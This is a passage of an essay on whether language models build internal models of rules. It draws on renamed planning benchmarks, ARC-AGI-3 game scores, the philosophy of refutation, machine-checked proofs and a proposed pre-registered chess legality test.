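Holding people and machines to the same standard also doesn't require the same verdict on both. We have other evidence about people. For example, someone who calls 798 odd can halve it and find the mistake. A person who is almost certain that adults understand even numbers will stay nearly certain after seeing that error, while equally strong evidence could change their mind about an unfamiliar machine. Shared mistakes also don't show that a machine has a model of the rules, since two systems that both relied on surface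 patterns could make them too.

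## Planning problems with the names replaced: what later success says about earlier failure

People find the Wason task easier when it is about beer and ages than when it is about letters and numbers. Researchers have tested language models in a similar way with planning problems, which require finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Between 2022 and 2024, models failed almost completely when testers replaced the meaningful words in these problems, and several researchers concluded that language models cannot plan. Newer models solve much harder problems with the words replaced in the same way.

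The usual example is Blocksworld, where a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is to put A on B. The hand has to move C before it can lift A, so the shortest plan has four actions. The right-hand column shows the same plan with every name replaced.

| Step | With names | With names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | xq4 o3 o1 |
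| 2 | Put down C | pl8 o3 |
| 3 | Pick up A | wz1 o1 |
| 4 | Stack A on B | gd5 o1 o2 |

Each action has conditions and effects. The hand can unstack C from A only if C is on A, nothing is on C and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds C, and nothing is on A. Testers usually write these rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with one file for the actions and another for the objects, starting state and goal. A language model receives both files in its prompt.

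Obfuscation replaces the names and leaves the structure unchanged. The condition for the first action becomes "r7 holds between o3 and o1, m2 holds of o3, and v9 holds". A classical planner, a program that searches for plans, does equally well on both versions because it never uses the meaning of a name. The prompt still states every rule, so unlike the chess tests, this test depends only on whether a system can form a model of the rules from a description and use it, not on whether it learned the rules in training.

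### Why the early failures seemed decisive

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues ran the best-known early tests. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports that in one of these studies, from 2023, leading models solved fewer than 3% of standard planning problems. Larger models did better on Blocksworld, but *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, reported that obfuscating the names reduced even the largest models' performance to almost nothing.

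Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) summarise the critics' inferences in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. Valmeekam and colleagues held that language models retrieve approximate plans and cannot simulate how actions change a state. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that models had no internal world model and so could not produce correct plans alone, though they could assist a planning system.

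This was a strong form of the argument from failure because the original and renamed versions of a problem have the same states and the same shortest plan. Neither plan length nor the amount of search can therefore explain a difference in scores.

However, replacing the names can make a problem harder to read. In a footnote, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* criticizes some disguised versions for using English words unnaturally, so that one object could "feast" another. Others used random strings of 16 characters, which the post describes as nearly incomprehensible to a person too. A solver has to copy such strings exactly and remember what each one does, and it can fail at either even if it plans well.

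### How much the names matter

To measure the effect of the names alone, Debnath and colleagues gave 40 small Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, a model without extended reasoning, and replaced a growing share of the names for actions and relations. A program checked each plan by carrying it out. The model solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40% with all of them replaced.

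The shortest plan for each problem stayed the same throughout, so Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the meaning of the words. The extra failed plans contained actions that were badly written or broke a condition. A badly written action may be only a copying mistake, whereas breaking a condition is like making an illegal chess move. The researchers report the two together, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing track of the blocks. The study is also small, with 40 problems, of which the model solved 27 at the start and 16 at the end.

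As in the Tower of Hanoi, small errors add up over a long plan. The 40 problems came from a set in which the typical problem needed about four actions. If errors are independent, solving 67.5% of four-action problems with the original names means getting about 91% of actions right, and solving 40% with the new names means getting about 80% right. At those rates, a model would solve 21% of 16-action problems with the original names and under 3% with the new ones. A model that follows the rules most of the time could therefore score near zero on disguised problems.

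Familiar names don't guarantee success either. The same model solved almost none of the study's logistics problems, even though their names were meaningful.

### 360 new problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested much stronger models on much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (first published in November 2025 and since updated). PlanBench, the standard earlier test set, has Blocksworld problems with at most 5 blocks and 16 actions. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Some of their Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks and need more than a thousand actions.

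The models had no tools and one attempt at each problem. Their prompt contained the two PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. A standard validation program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, two of them winners at the 2023 competition, for up to 30 minutes per problem. They then replaced all the names with random strings and ran the language models again.

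| System | Solved with names (of 360) | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | none |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | none |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
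| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best planner when the names had meaning, and only three fewer when the names were meaningless. The planners needed far less computing power, often a few seconds on one processor, but that is irrelevant to whether the language model followed the rules. A valid plan of several hundred actions is very strong evidence that the model followed them, because each action's conditions must hold in the state produced by the earlier actions.

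Every language model that solved any problems solved fewer when the names were replaced, so they all made some use of the names' meaning. But models that planned about equally well relied on it to different degrees. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nearly the same number of problems with the original names, but with the names replaced, DeepSeek-R1 solved 64 fewer and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 fewer.

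Even with the names replaced, Gemini 3.1 Pro often worked out the domain in its written reasoning. For example, it identified Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the grid and the pushing rule. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban, Floortile (robots painting tiles) and Transport (delivering packages), but never Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies), Miconic (running a lift), Rovers (exploring a planet) or Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts).

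If Gemini scored well on disguised problems because it recognised the domains, it should have lost more in the domains it didn't recognise. It lost seven problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. In the four unrecognised domains, its score of 134 was between Scorpion Maidu's 129 and DecStar's 142. These results make recall of known domains a poor explanation for the high score, but memory may still have helped, since a model could use a familiar structure without naming it in its reasoning.

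Gemini's ability varies by domain. Childsnack and Spanner, whose plans repeat the same few actions, account for 84 of those 134 successes. Gemini solved 15 disguised Rovers problems, while each planner solved at least 28. But it solved only 16 with meaningful names, so the disguise isn't what made them hard. Gemini also wrote much longer reasoning on disguised problems in general, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, so a higher limit might have raised its score.

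Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, went beyond replacing names and rewrote Blocksworld problems as abstract operations on a graph (a set of points joined by lines), which hides that the problem involves towers. Gemini 3 Pro solved ordinary Blocksworld problems that required collecting and stacking more than 100 blocks. On the graph version, it began to fail occasionally at around 90 and failed consistently above 150. Bohnet and colleagues note that the graph format is also much less common, so the failures on smaller problems could come from the loss of meaning or from the unusual format.

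### From one generation to all language models

The simplest explanation of this history is that the early models lacked something that later ones have. If so, scores on disguised problems should rise from one generation to the next, as they did from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. The early models should also have failed any fair test, but the evidence for that is weaker. GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.1, is a reasoning model, and Corrêa and colleagues think that training for reasoning probably explains the jump in scores between them. That training could have created the ability to follow unfamiliar rules or given models a way to use an ability they already had. Qwen, which didn't have this training, succeeded 16 times with every name replaced, which suggests that it could already follow disguised rules for a few steps.

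Many critics made a broader claim about language models in general. Suppose one hypothesis is that no language model can ever plan from rules alone, and another is only that the models of 2022 to 2024 could not. Under both, every model from those years would fail, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and even a large number of failures could hardly favour one over the other. Testing more models from the same years would not have helped, since they shared much of their design and training.

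To support the broader claim, a critic needed other evidence, such as a trend across model sizes. If scores on disguised problems stay near zero as models grow, growth alone may not be enough, and *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* treated such a trend as the strongest evidence for this. A critic could also have argued from the design of the network, but the same post cites a mathematical result showing that a transformer can in principle reason generally if it writes out intermediate steps. The result doesn't guarantee that training will produce such reasoning, but it means the design alone can't rule it out.

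The post also said in advance which results would support each side. Little improvement from GPT-5, for example, would strengthen the sceptics' case. The post's author changed position within four months, because OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both ordinary and disguised Blocksworld. GPT-5 later solved 152 disguised problems, most of them probably harder than any in the early tests.

A critic can still defend the narrower claim that language models without extended reasoning can't plan from unfamiliar descriptions. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the long problems, which supports the claim for problems of that length. But this narrower claim is about how developers train models and how long they let them work, and it gives no reason to expect the next model to fail.

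Given this history, the early failures seem to be sound evidence about what those models could do under the test conditions, but very weak evidence about their successors.

### Games without instructions

Training on similar problems could also explain the later successes. The competition domains and the method of disguising them were public by 2023, so developers could have generated any number of such problems and trained models on them. Success on new problems from the same generator doesn't rule this out. If such training is the whole explanation, models should do badly on a new kind of problem and improve quickly once its format is public.

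The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, looks like a test of the first prediction. It consists of 135 small grid games that come without instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. People solved all of the games. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the highest score among the first models tested was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that kept up with the planners on disguised problems.

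The models must have completed very few levels, because the severe scoring can't be the main cause of the low figures. For each level, the scoring divides the number of actions a good first-time human player took by the number the model took and squares the result, so a model that needs ten times as many actions gets 1%. But the foundation planned to stop models at about five times the human number, and a level completed at that limit would still earn about 4%.

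The models could evidently read the games, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one known game with software that people had written for that game. The same approach scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. The larger difference from the planning problems is that a PDDL file states the rules and these games do not. Gemini 3.1 Pro could apply rules it had never seen in that form, but it could not discover them by experiment.

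ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI tools compared each model's reasoning with a written solution, and a person checked the findings. The most common failure was to notice what a control did without working out how it served the goal. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth action that one control turned a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to paint the target picture.

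Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 misidentified a key-matching game as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball at bricks. In other cases, a model won a level despite having the rules wrong. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets to the end.

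The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* expected these findings to encourage critics who regard language models as pattern matchers, and the Breakout mistake fits that view. The other errors look more like partial or false models of the rules than like no model at all. Opus 4.7, for example, formed a definite but wrong theory about clicking and acted on it consistently. The analysis of GPT-5.5 comes from a separate run designed to make it explain itself, so its stated ideas may not match what it did in the scored games.

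### From under 1% to nearly 100%

The best scores rose from under 1% in March to nearly 100% in September. These scores depend heavily on whether a model keeps its reasoning from one move to the next. The foundation's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other setup uses software from the model's developer to preserve the reasoning.

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
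|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and its higher figure is OpenAI's own. The second row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the other two from the foundation's results of 4 December. Claude Fable 5.2 leads those results on the standard setup with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%, without labelling the setup.

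One large auxiliary factor is that the model loses its reasoning between moves. A person who forgot after every move why they had made it would also struggle to learn a game. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with software that preserved its state, even with its reasoning setting at "none". In the standard setup at maximum reasoning, it scored 62.7%. But this factor probably doesn't explain the scores from March. Keeping its reasoning multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about five, and the same gain would raise a March score of 0.37% to less than 2%.

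GPT-6 Astra also behaved quite differently from the models in the 160 recordings. ARC Prize found that it wrote out the workings of each game as logical rules, invented a shorthand to track the state, and used it to plan. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Writing out the rules while learning an unfamiliar game and then playing it efficiently is much stronger evidence of a model of the rules than writing them out alone, which is weak evidence because a language model can state the rules of chess and then break them.

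Part of the improvement may well come from practice on similar games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed it after the benchmark's format became public. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on the genre, though the Witness results don't show what data Anthropic used.

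This is the best evidence that training on similar puzzles contributed, but it concerns one model and a few games. If the scored ARC-AGI-3 games stayed out of public view, as the foundation intends, such training can't have supplied their answers. At most, models learned from it how games of this type tend to work and how to investigate them. Someone who has learned to work out new card games by playing many others still has to learn the rules of each new one, and we wouldn't call that memorisation.

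If practice explains the models' success, it also limits how far that success extends. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, so a model trained on many of them might still fail where the rules involve chance or hidden information. There is less evidence of such a limit in planning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro lost as few problems in the domains it didn't recognise as in those it did. A stronger test would use planning domains that researchers invent after a model's training ends, with actions unlike those in any published competition. It would compare the model's scores on these with its scores on familiar domains that are equally hard for classical planners.

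## Whether the claim can be refuted

Success on renamed planning problems changed some critics' minds, but a determined critic could have explained it away. Someone who believes that language models have no model of the rules can attribute every success to training data that outsiders can't search, and every failure to the missing model. Someone who believes the opposite can also explain any result, by attributing failures to bad prompts and successes to understanding. No result will change the mind of a person who reasons in either of these ways.

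Under the odds rule, neither the sceptic nor the defender can dismiss one result of a test as uninformative and still count the other as evidence. Suppose the sceptic says that leaked answers would let a system without the rules pass a test 80% of the time, as often as a system with them. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. But both systems also fail 20% of the time, so a failure has a ratio of 1 too, and the sceptic can't count it as evidence. Likewise, if the defender says that bad prompts make a system with the rules fail as often as one without them, then both also succeed equally often, and a success is no evidence of understanding.

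On a test that nearly every system passes, a sceptic can without inconsistency give a failure more weight than a success, but enough successes will still outweigh a failure. If a system with a model of the rules passes each item 99% of the time, and a system without one passes 90% of the time, then 99 successes and one failure on independent items favour the view that the system has a model of the rules by about 1,250 to 1.

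If a success would make a tester more confident that a system has a model of the rules, a failure should make the tester less confident. In the earlier illustrative example, systems with such a model fail 20% of the time and systems without one fail 90% of the time. A tester who starts at 50% confidence should then move to 89% after a success and 18% after a failure. Weighting these two figures by the probability of each result gives an average of 50%, the tester's starting confidence.

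Leaked answers and bad prompts do happen, so either excuse may be correct in a particular case. The mistake is to wait for the result before deciding whether an excuse applies.

### Popper and Lakatos

Karl Popper proposed that a hypothesis is scientific only if evidence could in principle refute it. He reasoned that no number of observations can prove a universal statement, but one counterexample can refute it. "No language model can plan from rules alone" is a universal statement, so a single model that reliably plans from rules alone would refute it.

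The claim that a particular language model lacks a model of the rules of chess is harder to refute, because a system without one will sometimes make a legal move by luck. The claim makes some results improbable but excludes none. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) notes that Popper's idea of falsification does not extend directly to probabilistic hypotheses like this. Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as excluded. In a dispute about chess, the two sides would have to agree on a score that a system without a model of the rules would almost never reach.

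The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's criterion was too strict when applied to single theories. Scientists protect a central claim by changing the assumptions around it, as astronomers did when they proposed that Neptune existed, and Lakatos thought they were often right to do so. He called such a change progressive if it predicted something new and the prediction came true. If the changes only explained known results, he called the research programme degenerating.

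By Lakatos's standard, the leaked-answers explanation is progressive when it predicts that scores will drop on freshly written problems and they do, as happened with GPT-4 and the physics questions. The bad-prompt explanation is progressive when someone finds a prompt that works. But Lakatos set no deadline, and a programme that looks degenerate can recover, so his criterion is better for judging a series of excuses over several years than for interpreting one test result.

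### Closed data and unpublished attempts

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026), titled *The Refutability Gap* in its January version, applies Popper's criterion to claims that language models reason. Mossel argues, for four reasons, that nobody can refute these claims under current practice.

Companies keep their training data private, so outsiders can't check whether a supposed discovery is new. They also keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. The full conversation with the model would show how much of the idea came from the researchers, but they seldom publish it. They also seldom publish failed attempts, which makes the successes look more typical than they are.

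Mossel therefore asks for four things to be public whenever someone credits a discovery to an AI system:

- the exact code used to train the model
- the full training data, in searchable form
- the model's architecture and weights (its internal numbers)
- the complete log of prompts and responses

Mossel considers the data the most important and the log the easiest to provide. IBM's Granite models already meet the first three requirements.

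Most of these complaints apply equally to claims that models do not reason. A critic who reports an illegal chess move from a chat window may be unable to reproduce it after the model is updated. If the critic leaves out the prompt and the number of games played, readers can't tell whether the error was typical. Closed training data are the exception, because a hidden copy of the answer could explain a success but not a failure. They still weaken the argument from failure, which needs some reason to think that the failed problems were less familiar than the ones the model solved.

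Mossel does not apply the standard evenly. Mossel concludes that we can't choose between reasoning and retrieval because the data, transcripts and models are closed, but also treats one study as evidence of approximate retrieval. In that study, models did much worse on school mathematics problems after researchers changed the names or numbers. If we can't choose between the two explanations, this result can't settle the question either. It is more reasonable to treat both the drop in scores and the successes as limited evidence.

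The four requirements are also stricter than Popper's criterion. Anyone with access to a model can test the claim that it distinguishes legal from illegal moves on random chess boards, and enough errors would refute it without any disclosure from the company. Testers can establish that the boards are new by counting the possible boards. The requirements matter more when someone credits a model with one particular discovery, since nobody can draw a thousand similar discoveries at random. Even full access to the training data might not settle such a case because, as Mossel points out, the data may contain the same idea in another language or formulation.

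### A critic who discounted later success in advance

The April 2025 forum post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* said in advance that certain successes would not count. Its author gave several models a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid, and asked for the shortest solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved a piece onto an occupied square, and pieces vanished and reappeared in its diagrams. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each made at least one diagonal move, which the prompt prohibited, and admitted the mistake when the author pointed it out.

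The author took these and other failures as strong evidence that language models would need new breakthroughs to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle about as wide a range of new problems as people can. But the author wrote that later success on the same tasks would be "zero evidence" that models could reach AGI, because developers who read the post could easily train a model on the listed tasks, and that model might still fail on others. The original failures mattered because nobody had trained the models specifically on these tasks, so the models would have had to generalise to succeed.

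It is nearly consistent to count a model's failure on a new task as evidence of bad generalisation but give no weight to a later model's success on it, because publishing a task changes what success on it shows. This can still look like a refusal to accept counterevidence. Suppose a model that generalises well passes an unpublished task 90% of the time, and one that generalises badly passes it 10% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds of bad generalisation by 9. Now suppose that after publication there is a 95% chance that developers train the next model on the task, and that this training guarantees success. The good generaliser then passes 99.5% of the time and the bad one 95.5%, so a success multiplies the odds of good generalisation by only 1.04. If the chance of training on the task is 50%, a success multiplies them by 1.7. Giving success no weight is therefore a fair approximation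 only if developers almost certainly trained on the task.

The first models reported to solve the puzzle almost certainly hadn't been trained on the post. Readers soon reported in the comments that o1, o3 and o4-mini had solved it, and o1 had been on the market since December 2024. The author's reason for ignoring later successes therefore doesn't apply to these. They are still weak evidence that the models could track the board themselves, because readers reported that o1 and o3 each wrote a standard search program, which keeps track of the pieces for the model. Claude 3.7 had also written one, and found the correct 15-move solution, when the post's author first asked in general terms how to solve such puzzles. Its original failure was therefore partly that it didn't use a method it already had.

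The author's wider view could be refuted. The author wrote in the post that a return to steady improvement from larger models would count against it, and was 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. After a discussion in the comments about what longer reasoning could fix, the author lowered this confidence to at most 30%.

In the same comments, the author predicted that models would keep showing "puzzling deficiencies" in important tasks they had not been trained on. That is much harder to refute, because a critic who tries enough tasks will find failures even in a very reliable system. The prediction would be testable if the author said how to select the tasks and what share of them a model must fail for the prediction to hold.

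One commenter observed that new models had repeatedly done things people said language models could never do. The author replied that the record could equally support the opposite view, since people kept announcing that the latest model had gone beyond sophisticated templates and kept being wrong. Both descriptions fit the same history because neither side had said in advance what would count as going beyond templates.

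### Solutions to open problems

When a model solves a problem nobody had solved before, we can tell that it didn't copy a finished answer, even if we can't inspect its training data. The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been proved incapable of accepting an incorrect proof.

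The check shows that the proof is correct, but not how much of it came from Claude. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he had Claude work with him on combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided the work to the right analogous situation. He says Claude then got far ahead of him. The proof is therefore joint work by an expert and a model, and it doesn't show what Claude would have done without him.

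People played a smaller part in most of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and used one fixed procedure for most of the results. The exceptions included a major result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that most results came from a single prompt, with an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

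Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, and these are the strongest evidence.

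Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. A week before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians had made a similar request in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It asked companies to publish their prompts, summaries of the model's reasoning and the costs, and to say how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model had failed to solve. OpenAI published the number of problems attempted and some summaries of the reasoning. But it did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

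The failed attempts affect our estimate of how often the model succeeds, but they don't suggest that the correct proofs were luck. Suppose a system with no grasp of mathematics could somehow get each step of a 200-step proof right 90% of the time. It would complete the proof less than once in a billion tries, and in 4,000 tries its chance of completing it at least once would be about three in a million.

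An open problem also isn't necessarily hard. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to three OpenAI models in turn, each working on what the one before had left unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a check by another copy of the model. Among the counterexamples that passed in the first two rounds, an AI reviewer classed about 60% as ones that a specialist would routinely try. Some exploited careless wording, for example by using a single-point graph that the conjecture was probably meant to exclude.

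Even the label "open" can be wrong. When Jenne and colleagues had a stronger model recheck 2,261 conjectures that an earlier filter had marked as open, it rejected 337 of them. A solution may also exist only in private. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas for the solution it announced in September. OpenAI denied this. In *Slopocalypse*, a blog post about the October release, Peter Woit of Columbia University asks whether those proofs also drew on mathematicians' private work. This is a serious concern where someone was close to a solution, but private work is a poor explanation for hundreds of results in many fields, or for a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

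Sceptics have another explanation, which doesn't require a hidden answer. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* passed on the computer scientist Cal Newport's explanation that the model had patiently applied existing techniques in a direction mathematicians had neglected because they believed the conjecture was true. Newport drew on the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who had read the model's full output. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* added that a mathematician had got the same result from a model already on sale, so the discovery did not show that OpenAI's newer model was more capable.

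These are good reasons not to infer superhuman insight or rapid progress. But anyone who gives them accepts that the model did more than retrieve an answer. To combine known techniques into a long, correct proof, a system has to keep track of what it has established and which steps are allowed next. Sceptics may be right to call this recombination, but it is compatible with having a model of the rules.

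The machine-checked proofs refute the claim that language models only ever retrieve finished answers. They don't show that every model reasons, or that the models that produced them have a model of the rules in other domains. Claude could help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still overlook a check in a random chess position. A checked proof also doesn't show how many invalid steps the model tried first. If a model can run Lean while it works, Lean will reject its invalid steps, much as the chess engine's code prevents illegal moves.

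### A test fixed in advance

Mathematicians have already run a test that meets many of these demands. In the first round, *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten research questions that they had solved but never shared, and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. In the second, *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves. Before the test, each contributor described in writing how new the argument was and how hard the problem was. The organisers allowed only publicly available models, kept complete logs, and had about 30 experts grade the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

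At least one of the four systems produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. One proof impressed the referees with its new approach. No system made real progress on another problem. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting its author's published proof of a similar result, and several solutions borrowed the author's phrasing without citing the paper. The logs and reports are public, so readers can see which successes depended on a close precedent.

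The same precautions would work for chess. Suppose a sceptic and a defender disagree about whether a particular language model has a model of the rules for legal moves. They test it with questions that each give a position and a move, and the language model has to say whether the move is legal. Half the moves are legal, and the rest are divided equally among four kinds of violation: the piece doesn't move that way, another piece blocks its path, the destination holds a piece of the same side, or the move leaves the player's own king under attack. The two sides draw a random number only after the company has released a fixed version of the language model, and a program uses that number to generate the questions.

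They measure a position's novelty by counting the pieces on squares where that kind of piece rarely appears in a database of recorded games. They sort the positions into four levels of novelty, with 400 questions at each. The levels have the same mix of piece counts, numbers of legal moves and positions in check, so that the more novel positions aren't simply harder.

The model sees every question in two notations and may not use code or other tools. Each side writes a prompt. They use a separate set of practice questions to choose between the prompts and to set the reasoning limit, which they raise until accuracy stops improving. Chess players who know the rules answer the same questions as the model, with as much time and paper as they want. Afterwards, the two sides publish every answer, including unfinished ones.

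They must also agree on what each hypothesis predicts. Suppose they expect a system with the rules to answer 95% of the questions correctly at every level, and a system without them to answer 70% correctly at the strangest level. On 400 questions at that level, the first system would average 380 correct answers and almost never get fewer than 360. The second would average 280 and get more than 300 only about once in 80 tests. They could therefore agree to interpret the results as follows.

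| Result | Agreed interpretation |
|---|---|
| At least 360 correct at every level, in both notations | Evidence for a model of the rules |
| At least 360 correct at the most familiar level but 300 or fewer at the strangest, in both notations | Evidence against |
| A large drop in only one notation | The model reads that notation badly; no evidence either way |
| About 350 correct at every level, with nearly all errors about the king's safety | An incomplete model that lacks one rule; unfamiliarity is not the cause |
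| The human players also do much worse on strange boards | The strange boards are harder; no evidence either way |
| Anything else | Undecided |

A system that applied every rule except the one about the king's safety would score 350, because it would miss the 50 illegal moves that break that rule.

An unforeseen cause could give a low score to a system that has a model of the rules, or a high score to one that lacks it. If both sides put the chance of each at 5%, a clear result can change the odds by a factor of at most about 20. A sceptic who was 90% sure that the system lacked a model of the rules could drop to about 31% after a clear pass, and a defender who was 90% sure that it had one could drop to the same figure after a clear failure. If either of them rejects these numbers before the test, the other learns that the result would not have mattered.
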